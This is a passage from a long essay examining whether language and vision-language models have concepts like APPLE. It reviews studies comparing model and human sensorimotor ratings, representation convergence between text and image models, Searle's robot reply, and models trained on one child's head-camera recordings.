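The first results suggested that text contains a good deal of sensory information. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) reports that Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models arrange colour words in much the same way as people perceive the colours. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave text-only models a few examples that tied words to directions or colours, and the models could extend the pattern to new cases. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models judge how similar two sensations were in six domains, including pitch,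 colour and taste. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six.

Colours, pitches and directions are favourable cases because each forms a simple circle or line. The concept APPLE is more complex because it involves several senses at once, along with the actions of biting, picking and peeling.

### Eighteen ratings for 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made a much broader comparison, using two published sets of ratings. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting, large, concrete or easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, 3,500 people rated how far they experience things through each of six senses, including interoception (the sense of what is happening inside the body), and through actions with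 each of five parts of the body. These 11 scales and seven from the Glasgow norms gave 18 dimensions for about 4,442 words.

Four models each rated the same words four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The models received almost the same instructions as the people. But when asked to what extent "you" experience something, they kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

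People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers judged the models against people's agreement with one another. They correlated the ratings of pairs of people, then correlated each model's ratings with those of individuals. A model did well on a dimension if its correlations with people were not reliably lower than those between people.

| Domain | Dimensions | Comparisons (four models) | Model not reliably below human agreement |
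|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 5 | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes in the sensory and motor rows. Neither text-only model reached human agreement on any sense or any part of the body. Sample size is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had only 105 pairs of people for each sense, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow scale, and a shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs.

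A model could rate each dimension fairly well and still get the relations between words wrong. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore also compared similarity structures, using representational similarity analysis. Suppose someone rates apples 4 for taste and 3 for touch, pears 4 and 2, and hammers 0 and 4. If we plot the three words as points, apple and pear are 1 apart, apple and hammer 4.1, and pear and hammer 4.5. The researchers calculated such distances for every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two lists. A model that gave every rating one point higher than the person did would produce the same distances, so the correlation would be 1 even though none of the ratings matched.

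By this measure, the OpenAI models' correlations were only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for sensory ratings than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.2 lower for motor ratings. The Google models' correlations were more than 0.2 lower for both. The models were therefore weaker on motor ratings in both analyses, while their weakness on sensory ratings depended on the model and the measure. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may write less about their movements than about what they perceive, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

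### Whether pictures explain GPT-4's lead

To find out whether training on images helped, Xu, Peng and colleagues first measured how closely each dimension is related to vision by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining, 0.62 for concreteness, and close to 0 for taste and actions of the torso. They then calculated how much better GPT-4 agreed with people than GPT-3.5 did on each dimension. GPT-4 gained most on the dimensions related to vision, and the strength of a dimension's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.70). It accounted for 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM.

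We would expect this pattern if images had helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. It was newer and generally more capable, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained either model. Some of the gains also have little to do with how things look. GPT-4's correlation with people on concreteness was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5, but judging that justice is more abstract than an apple doesn't require images. On pleasantness, which is only weakly related to vision, GPT-3.5 had already reached 0.90 and had little room to improve.

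GPT-4's improvement on taste is even harder to explain by its training on images, because taste ratings are almost unrelated to visual ones. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below their agreement with one another. For GPT-4 the gap was 0.05, a larger improvement by this measure than on any other dimension. Xu, Peng and colleagues also briefly checked DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, and it did about as well as GPT-4. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that training on images made GPT-4 better.

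### The same question put to newer models

All four of these models are long out of date, and GPT-4's answers date from mid-2023. The closest thing to a repeat is *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which tested 21 models on an older rating task with 751 nouns. For each noun, a model rated from 1 to 7 how far it agreed with 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Five of the statements were about the senses, but only one was about movement. The table gives the correlations between some of the models' ratings and people's average ratings. The numbers in the Llama and Qwen names are sizes in billions of adjustable parameters, and "VL" marks a vision-language version.

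| Model | Senses | Movement | All 14 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.839 | 0.583 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.868 | 0.393 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.883 | 0.119 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.846 | 0.432 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (text only) | 0.729 | 0.495 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | −0.161 | 0.528 | 0.341 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | 0.807 | 0.375 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.300 | 0.557 | 0.517 |

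Two independent groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 across all 14 statements, so the best model scores about 0.1 below this human ceiling. More recent models have outperformed all of these.

The poor sensory ratings of 2023 now look more like a limitation of those models than of text. Two text-only models in the table rate the senses well, and Qwen3 8B rates them much better than its vision-language relative does. Both Llama models learned from text, but the correlation is slightly negative for the smaller one and 0.73 for the larger, which shows how much size can matter. A difference in scale could therefore produce gains like GPT-4's without any pictures. Ratings of movement are still poor, and larger models are not reliably better at them, but a single statement is weak evidence for a claim about all motor knowledge.

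Large language models may also do well on these tests because their training data included some of the ratings used to test them, which psychologists publish online. For this reason, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) tests whether simple word vectors, rather than large language models, contain enough information to predict people's ratings. Memorisation would not easily explain why large language models do so badly on movement, though, since the published ratings cover that too.

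### What models list when nobody names the senses

A rating question specifies which sense the model should consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the models a freer task, which was to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The models saw an example in which "sympathy" was followed by "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another language model then sorted the answers into four groups: things people sense or do (hug), social situations (friends), feelings and other inner states (joy), and verbal associations (sun). For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each group and correlated these shares with those from human participants.

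No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, the models gave clues to help a partner guess a word. The results for 235 abstract words were similar, with a correlation of at most 0.37 for the models, compared with 0.92 for people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

In the first experiment, inner states made up 32.5% of people's answers but 13.5% of GPT-5.4's. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and about 45% of GPT-5.4's. The models' answers also agreed with one another much more than with people's, perhaps because the models were trained in similar ways on overlapping text.

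The limit of 0.38 applies to models trained to follow instructions. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested two base models, trained only to predict text. With the same prompt, the base version of Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 and its instruction-following version 0.36. The figures for a small Gemma model were 0.41 and 0.37. Some of the gap may therefore come from teaching models to behave like assistants, although base models need extra examples in the prompt, which can influence their answers.

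The results for concrete words matter more for APPLE. The clue experiment included 119 concrete words, for which the sorting used different groups. For "apple", these would be the kind of thing it is (fruit), its features (crisp), the situations it occurs in (a packed lunch) and people's thoughts and feelings about it (tempting). Correlations with people ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.92.

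Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but their figures suggest that it is also large for concrete ones, though smaller. The best model reached 58% of the ceiling for concrete words and 40% for abstract ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best on concrete words and was also the model used to sort all the answers. This probably didn't bias the result, since its sorting matched human coders' labels slightly better than two human coders matched each other.

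The gap between ratings and lists remained when the researchers compared the two tasks on 93 shared words and three shared categories, so it was not only due to the tasks using different words and categories. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for lists. So the models have much of the information but do not list it as people do. Barsalou would expect this of a learner without simulations. A person who thinks of sympathy may re-enact an occasion and report how it felt, whereas a model's answers depend on which words tend to appear with "sympathy" in text.

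However, a list also depends on what the speaker takes the task to be. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised its score from 0.27 to 0.34, while asking it to recall its own experiences lowered the score to 0.21. People born blind also list fewer perceptual features than sighted people, but nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept PENCIL. The lists therefore support the claim that models and people have different conceptions more strongly than the claim that models lack the concepts.

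Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this information inside two Gemma models, using a method that splits a network's activity into many features. One feature responded mainly to edible things and correlated at 0.58 with people's sensory ratings. When they strengthened a sensory feature, the model listed more things that people sense or do. This is a small step towards showing the causal role that Pavlick thinks an internal representation of "apple" must have, though some of the features also responded to words outside their supposed category.

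### Concepts inferred from descriptions

The word "apple" can also refer to a company, so its vector is an imperfect measure of a model's concept of the fruit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a description instead of the word. They gave a model a few descriptions, each paired with the word it described, and then a new description with the word missing. For apples, the new description might be "a round fruit with crisp flesh and a core". They recorded the model's internal state just before it supplied the word, and treated that state as its representation of the concept. Their main model was Llama 3 70B, a base model trained on text alone.

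The model supplied exactly the right word for 79.5% of the descriptions when given one example, and for 89.5% when given 24. The researchers also tried to mislead it by pairing the description being tested with a meaningless label in one of the examples. If that was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, which a simple lookup table would not do.

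They then compared the model's internal states with several kinds of human judgement. They sorted things into broad categories, such as food and animals, by choosing the category whose average state was closest, and were right 90.6% of the time. Storing individual members instead of averages worked about as well, so the result does not favour prototypes over exemplars. They also used the states to place things on scales, such as animals by size or speed. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales, with a median of 0.82.

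The model did less well on a task like the one Connolly and colleagues gave to blind people. People looked at pictures of three things and chose the odd one out, and the model's states predicted their choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model could be expected to exceed about 67.7%, because people disagree with one another. The model's score was therefore a little over halfway between guessing and the highest score that could be expected. It made most of its errors where people had relied on colour or texture.

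Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this with the findings on people born blind. The resemblance is close for colour but not for texture, on which blind people did fairly well. They take their results to support conceptual-role semantics, because the relations between concepts in the model approximate those in people. That seems right for categories and many scales, but the relations were incomplete for how things look and feel, as a defender of the experience view would predict.

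### Whether models know which apples are typical

Rosch found that people rate an apple as a much better example of a fruit than an olive. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tests whether language models reflect such differences in typicality. It measures the cosine between the vector for a category member and the vector for the category name. If a model matches people's ratings, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. The models formed broad categories well, but these cosines correlated only modestly at best with people's typicality ratings. The layers that best separated categories tended to preserve the order of typicality within them poorly. Some older and simpler models did better than recent ones that generate text.

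However, the cosine between two word vectors measures typicality only indirectly. The vector for "apple" may lie some way from "fruit" because the word also appears in writing about phones and pies, rather than because the model represents apples as poor examples of fruit. Rosch asked her participants directly how typical each thing was. Models do much better when a question names what it is about, so comparing vectors may underestimate how well they could rate typicality if prompted directly.

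*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compares language models with Italian speakers on everyday categories and their kinds (Granny Smith, for example, is a kind of apple). For each category, the study uses two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one about the kind that came to people's minds most readily and one about the kind that came least readily. A model's answer counts as correct if the first sentence is more predictable to the model. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost 20% more accurate when people strongly preferred one kind over the other than when their preference was weak. Accuracy fell as the number of kinds that people could name increased.

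So the models partly capture which examples of a category people find more typical, and they do best where people's preferences are clearest. This may only reflect how often people mention each kind. Frequent mention is also part of what makes an example typical for people, so it is hard to separate frequency from typicality. Typicality is also a limited test of having a concept, because people rate some odd numbers as more typical than others, although all of them are equally odd.

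### Whether text and pictures lead to the same structure

The studies so far compared models with people. Another approach compares a language model with a vision model trained on images without captions. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. If that is right, a model trained on enough text about apples will relate them to other things much as a model trained on enough photographs does.

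Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. Each item's score is the share of these neighbours that match. If three of the ten captions nearest to a caption about an apple belong to images among the ten nearest to the apple's picture, the score is 0.3. More capable language models got higher average scores.

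With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of an apple may just be whatever food is in the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with far more images. For one pair of models, the average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. As the collection grows, each model has closer neighbours for the apple, but they are different items in each model. The nearest might be another apple lit from the same side in a vision model, and another caption about Bramleys in a language model. In the larger collections, the neighbours still overlapped fairly well between two vision models or between two language models.

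Agreement between text and images remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure, such as the division into broad categories, but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole difference. When the researchers ranked language models by their scores on reasoning tests, the most recent models did not follow the upward trend.

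They also compared full similarity structures, expressing the agreement between text and images as a share of the agreement between two vision models. That share was between 51% and 58% over all images, but between 77% and 85% within single classes of image. These figures don't fit a simple account in which the models agree on categories and disagree about everything inside them.

Other researchers disagree about how far models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence of overall structure largely disappeared, but different models still represented the same items as neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbours are a coarse measure in a collection of about a thousand items.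 By contrast, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share a structure that reflects even subtle distinctions in human judgements. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts convergence but proposes that models of every kind move towards the structure of language. That would favour text as a source of concepts, but it would also make similarity between models weaker evidence that they represent the world accurately.

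### Telling a text-only model to "see"

The measured agreement also depends on what the language model is doing. Huh and colleagues had models read each caption once. Wang and colleagues had text-only Qwen3 models continue writing after the caption, and averaged their internal states over the new text. This alone raised the agreement with a vision model. Prompting the largest Qwen3 model they tested to imagine seeing the scene raised it further and lowered the agreement with a model trained on sounds, while prompting it to imagine hearing the scene did the opposite.

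In one example, the caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model wrote about Thailand and neighbouring countries, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre. When asked to see the dish, the model described fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other foods.

Wang and colleagues tested whether arbitrary visual words would have the same effect. Adding ten random visual words to a caption lowered the agreement, so the descriptions have to suit the scene. Removing the sensory words from the model's own writing also lowered the agreement. They also had a Qwen3 model answer questions about pictures from written captions alone. The instruction to imagine seeing raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

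These results fit the gap between ratings and lists, since the model again had information about how things look but did not use it until prompted. However, the gain in the practical test was small, and most of the evidence comes from the kind of score, based on about a thousand items, that Koepke and colleagues consider coarse.

### Matching words to pictures without any captions

Working out from structure alone which word belongs with which picture is a harder test than finding that words and pictures share some structure. The case for conceptual roles requires this search for the pairing with the smallest mismatch. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, were the first to study it for language and vision models. They averaged many pictures of each kind of thing into one point, did the same for descriptions, and looked for the pairing that best preserved the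 distances between points. Across 33 vision models and 27 language models, they matched many small sets of categories with accuracy well above chance, but success depended heavily on which categories they chose.

That method still relied on people to sort the pictures into kinds. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, removed this help. Their program works in three steps:

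1. It divides the pictures into 30 clusters and the texts into 30 clusters, and pairs up the clusters so that the distances among them match as well as possible.
2. It uses these pairs to make a first guess at which text goes with which picture.
3. It rotates one set of points to fit the other, guesses again, and repeats.

The measure of success was the share of texts that the program ranked above the correct one for a given picture. A perfect match scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. Over 21 pairs of models, the average was 0.154. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. Unpaired matching can therefore place a picture of an apple among roughly the right texts, but usually not with its own caption.

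Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on this by combining several vision models into one space and several language models into another before looking for a match. They ran the search five times for each of 21 pairs of models. Matching one vision model with one language model failed in 68 of the 105 runs, and the combined method failed in none. The average error fell from 0.146 to 0.0099. At the lower figure, about 100 of 10,000 captions would rank above the correct one. The program correctly named what was in new photographs 19.6% of the time on average over ten tests, up from 10.9%.

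Bender and Koller's test with the jumping dogs put a learner in almost this situation. The matching programs can't count dogs in a picture, but their results show that unlinked text and photographs contain a good deal of information about how to link them. However, Yin and colleagues took their photographs and captions from a single collection, so both covered the same mix of subjects, even though no photograph had its own caption among the texts. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues also found a coarse match when the photographs and texts came from different collections.

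Such a match would partly answer the objection that one pattern of relations can fit different things. The combined method succeeded every time, so the real pattern is asymmetric enough to rule out most swaps, though perhaps not a swap of "apple" and "pear".

But the match would not show that a text-only model's word refers to apples. The researchers have both sets of points and the program that connects them, while the language model has only its own set. Even a perfect match would connect words only with photographs, which Søgaard calls weak reference, and Fodor would still require that apples cause the model's symbol to occur. Failure to find a match would not show a lack of reference either. If a model placed "elm" and "beech" so close together that no program could identify which was which, it would be in the same position as Putnam, who could not tell the trees apart but whose word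 "beech" still refers to beeches.

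## Whether cameras, sensors and robot bodies supply what text lacks

A text-only model can describe an apple without ever having received sensory input from one. Adding a camera would supply that input, but as numbers that the model multiplies and adds much as it does the numbers that stand for words. If more text cannot connect the word "apple" to the fruit, it is not obvious why a second stream of numbers should.

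### The man inside the robot

Researchers at Yale suggested to Searle that a robot with a computer inside it, a television camera for seeing, and arms and legs for acting would understand things, even if Schank's programs did not. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols, as before. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he passes back drive the motors, but he does not know this. The robot could pick an apple from a tree while the man inside knew nothing of apples, trees or arms. Searle added that anyone who asks for a robot already concedes his main point, that following rules about symbols is not enough.

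According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor accepted the concession but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a man sitting between the camera and the motors may be the wrong kind of connection with the world, but that this doesn't make every connection wrong. Margaret Boden objected that people, not their brains, understand things, so we can learn little about the robot from the ignorance of whatever plays the part of its brain. Tim Crane thought that if Searle went out and acted among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant.

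Searle's reasoning also seems to count against people, because the optic nerve carries electrical pulses and nothing red or round. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite estimates that about a million fibres leave each human retina and together carry roughly ten million bits per second. A clerk behind the eye who sorted these pulses by rule would not know that they came from an apple, yet the person sees the apple. Searle answers that brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program. He may be right, but he does not say which powers these are, and he calls it an empirical question whether something made of different material could have them.

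So pixels are not disqualified because they arrive as numbers. They also carry far more information than words do. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in the 17 languages that researchers have measured, so by these rough figures, one second of signals from the eye carries about as much information as three days of talk.

Contact with apples is still not enough for a concept. A webcam pointed at a fruit bowl outputs numbers that depend on the apples, but it has no concepts. A model that learns whether a picture and a caption belong together does more than the webcam, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that it is still learning which things tend to occur together, across pictures and words. Fodor would also require apples to cause the model's symbol in the right way, and Harnad would require the machine to use its input to find apples and interact with them.

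### From many views to one category

A camera's image of an apple from above, with its stalk in a hollow, shares few pixel values with an image of the same apple lying on its side or cut in half. The University of Houston (2018) gives this as the reason computers found triangles, chairs and cats so hard to recognise, since people see them in poses that do not resemble one another. Locke had said that the mind leaves out the differences, but his critics complained that he never explained how it does this.

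Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that deep convolutional networks, a kind of neural network designed for images, show how it can be done. The networks alternate between two operations. The first slides a small filter across the picture to look for one feature. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness values 10, 10, 200 and 200, and the filter subtracts each value from the one to its right. The result is 0, 190, 0, where the 190 marks an edge in the middle. If the edge lies one pixel further left, the values are 10, 200, 200 and 200, and the result is 190, 0, 0.

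The second operation, called pooling, keeps only the largest number in a small region. Here that is 190 in both cases, so the next layer receives evidence of an edge but not its exact position. That layer applies its own filters to edges and can respond to a corner wherever it falls. After many such rounds, a unit may respond to three joined corners at almost any size and angle. Training adjusts the filters to pick out features that help tell the categories apart.

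Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. It gives a good answer to Berkeley, who could not picture a triangle that was "all and none" of the particular kinds at once. Without forming such an image, the network turns each triangle into a pattern of activity. The differences between triangles affect this pattern less at every layer, until the patterns for equilateral and scalene triangles are close together and far from those for squares. Barsalou had suggested something similar with neurons for lines and corners, but these networks learn the features on their own and can sort real photographs.

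A rationalist will point out that the learner did not start from nothing. Engineers designed the network to slide the same filter over the whole picture, so it does not have to learn that an edge on the left is the same sort of thing as an edge on the right. This built-in structure concerns images in general, not fruit in particular. Buckner can accept it because the empiricism he defends rules out built-in knowledge of particular subjects but allows some built-in ways of processing. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on his later book, describes him as extending the same defence to a wide range of human and animal abilities, under the label "Domain General Modular Architecture".

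The networks also make mistakes that people do not. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined one thing's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People identified the object by its shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network did so about 22% of the time. That network would probably have called an apple with the skin of an orange an orange. When the researchers retrained it on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that surface texture was no longer a useful clue, it went by shape about 81% of the time. The mistake therefore came largely from the original training pictures, in which texture was usually a reliable clue.

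In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and showed a photograph of it to a version of CLIP. The model gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. A child who could read would say it was an apple with a label on it. That answer requires treating the apple and the label as two things, whereas the model only had to find the caption that best matched the whole picture. Infants who know few or no words can also keep track of one apple that rolls behind a jug and comes out again, which is a different ability from recognising apple-like features in a picture.

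### Sixty-one hours with one child

Most vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned photographs, far more than any child receives. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on recordings from one child, who wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of the child's waking life.

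Their model consists of two networks. One turns a frame into a vector, and the other turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training pulls together the vectors of frames and utterances from the same moment and pushes the others apart. In the form that Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give for a later version, the penalty for a frame *v* and its own utterance *u* is

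penalty = −ln [ exp(*v* · *u* / τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*v* · *u*<sub>j</sub> / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, and τ, which they set to 0.07, controls how sharply the model has to separate them. Suppose a frame shows a fruit bowl, and the frame's similarity is 0.3 to "want some apple?", 0.2 to "mind the stairs" and 0.1 to "where's the ball?". The first utterance, which is the right one, gets a share of 0.77, and the penalty is 0.26. If training raises its similarity to 0.4, its share becomes 0.93 and the penalty falls to 0.07. A second penalty works in the other direction, from utterances to frames. The procedure contains no rules about objects, nouns or pointing.

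The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture whose vector was most similar to the word's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. One test used frames from the child's recordings, covering 22 categories, and the other used photographs of 64 kinds of object, including apples, on a white background.

| Model | 22 categories, child's own view | 64 kinds of object, new photographs |
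|---|---|---|
| Child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| The same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, from 400 million captioned images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier given the category names directly | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The model in the second row had the same pictures and words as the first, but the researchers had broken the links between the pictures and the words, and it did no better than chance. So the first model's success depended on receiving words at about the time the things they named were in view.

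The model came within 5% of CLIP on 11 of the 22 categories. It did best on categories whose examples looked alike, such as cars and cribs, and did poorly on "toy", which covers things of many shapes. It also did poorly on "hand". The adults mostly said the word when the child was playing in sand, so the model linked "hand" with sand. Vong told Gibney, who reported on the study for Nature, that babies have a lot of experience with their own hands, and that this experience was "definitely a missing component" of the model.

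With the clean photographs, the model scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 kinds of object, though it beat chance on another 42. Some of the objects' names were very rare in the recordings. For example, "pizza" and "kayak" appeared three times each.

The model also bears on the old dispute between prototype and exemplar theories of concepts. It stores a single vector for "stairs", as a prototype theorist might expect, but the frames it matched to the word fell into two separate groups, one of indoor wooden stairs and one of a blue flight outdoors. A single summary can therefore pick out several groups of cases that look different, and Vong and colleagues did not have to design the model to do this.

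The main result fits Locke's account, since the model went from particular encounters to words that apply to new things. But the model passes only one of the five tests for having a concept, picking things out, and passes it unevenly. It was never asked, and could not have answered, whether a ball would roll or an apple had seeds. Its experience was also less passive than it looks, because the child had turned towards interesting things, picked them up and held them in front of the camera, and the adults had talked about what the child was doing. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the model benefited from this activity without having to do any of it.

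### More children, and how seldom the words fit

The child in the original study might have been unusually easy to learn from, and the test drew on the same videos as the training. To address both problems, Vong and Lake used software to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from three children. A model trained only on videos of the first child that didn't overlap with the test videos still scored 57.1% on the 22 categories. Training on all of that child's videos, about three and a half times as much data as in the original study, raised the score only to 63.2%.

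They then trained a separate model on each child's videos and tested it on 41 categories, including bananas and cereal. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. All beat the 25% expected from guessing, but the third child's model did clearly worse than the other two. After watching the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that this was because the third child's parents often talked to each other about things the child could not see.

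Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how often the speech infants hear matches what they see, using 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance fitted what the camera showed while someone was speaking. On average, 12.6% of utterances fitted well, with a range of about 8% to 16% across families. In a typical poor fit, a parent told a child about the cows they would see when they went back to Ohio. The scores are imperfect, since "Should I get you a fork?" scored high in a kitchen with no fork in view. But when eighty people tried to match utterances with frames, they did better on pairs that CLIP had scored highly.

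These figures make the success of the head-camera models more impressive and suggest why the models learn so much less than children. A child is more likely to see half an apple under a high chair than a whole one on a white background. Yang (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, concludes that better models will have to learn from few, varied and untypical examples.

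One response is to give the model more structure at the start. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first divides each frame into candidate objects and tracks them for a few seconds before and after an utterance. It then matches the utterance with all the tracked objects, which allows for a parent saying "apple" just before the apple comes into view. This is close to what rationalists say infants do. If models with this structure learned much faster from the same recordings than models without it, that would support the rationalist claim that a learner's starting structure matters at least as much as its senses, though it would not show that the structure in infants is innate.

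Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, searched the original head-camera model for categories it had no words for. "Rug" was not in the vocabulary of the parents' recorded speech, so the model had no vector for it. But one unit in its vision network responded to rugs, and the researchers could use that unit to pick out a picture of a rug from among others. Seeing can therefore produce at least the beginnings of a category before the learner has a word for it, as Locke and Mandler assumed.

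### Whether pictures improve answers given in words

A vision-language model can name an apple in a photograph, which a text-only model cannot do. Training on pictures might also change what the model knows when no picture is present. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to think it could. It traces how a small, purpose-built model comes to connect words with what they stand for, and finds the connections concentrated in the middle layers, where they affect the model's predictions. Similar trends appeared in a model that discussed pictures, so training can produce an internal link between picture and word that affects a model's output.

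Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, gave 30 models text-only tests. One task had 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. They asked, for example, whether a pineapple, persimmon, banana or pear has the roughest skin, and whether the elbows are higher than the hips when someone stands with hands behind the back. People got 86% right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69%.

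The most useful comparisons involve pairs in which developers had built a vision-language model on top of a particular text-only one.

| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built on it | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.25% | LLaVA 1.6 Vicuna 7B | 41.64% | 3.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.96% | LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B | 45.64% | 2.68 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL 7B | 51.00% | 1.64 |
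| Qwen2 72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL 72B | 63.89% | 1.57 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that vision gives no clear advantage. The vision-language models score 2.32 points higher on average, while the larger text-only Qwen2 model beats the smaller one by about 13 points. All four differences favour the vision-language models, so pictures may help, but these models also had extra training of other kinds, which could account for a gain of this size.

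A second task tested whether a model's vector for a sensory word such as "small" was closer to a synonym, "little", than to the opposite, "big". BERT, an early text-only model, did best overall, with 72.2%. CLIP did best on visual words, with 75.4%, but scored 65.1% on words for the other senses. CLIP learned from captioned pictures from the start, so its result hints that vision helps with visual words when it is part of a model's training throughout.

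Nearly all the models did worse on questions about sight than on questions about the other senses, probably because the visual questions were harder. Many of them required the model to work out how a shape would look when turned or folded, whereas a model can learn from ordinary writing about food that corn is less bitter than coffee. The models are at least two years old, and newer ones may do much better.

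These results seem to conflict with GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in Xu and colleagues' study of ratings. But those two models differed in much besides vision, whereas Yang and colleagues compared much more similar pairs. The tasks also differ, since rating how far people experience apples by sight takes one general fact about apples, while working out which way a folded shape faces takes several steps that a model might not learn even from millions of photographs.

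Training may also do little to make a model use visual input. If the words in a question already make the right answer likely, using the picture hardly reduces the model's training error. Xie and Alanwar report that vision-language models often answer questions about a picture without using it. In their own experiments with six such models, they made the picture and the text disagree and varied how reliable each was. An ideal observer would rely more on the picture as it became clearer. The models shifted in that direction, but only between 11% and 82% as far as they should have, and many of their answers copied the text. Such a model might well answer that an apple is red if the caption says so, even when the photograph shows a green one.

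### The smell of an apple in numbers

Photographs resemble what people see, but chemical data are nothing like a smell, so they are a clearer case of quantified data. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from a molecule's structure alone, how people would describe its smell.

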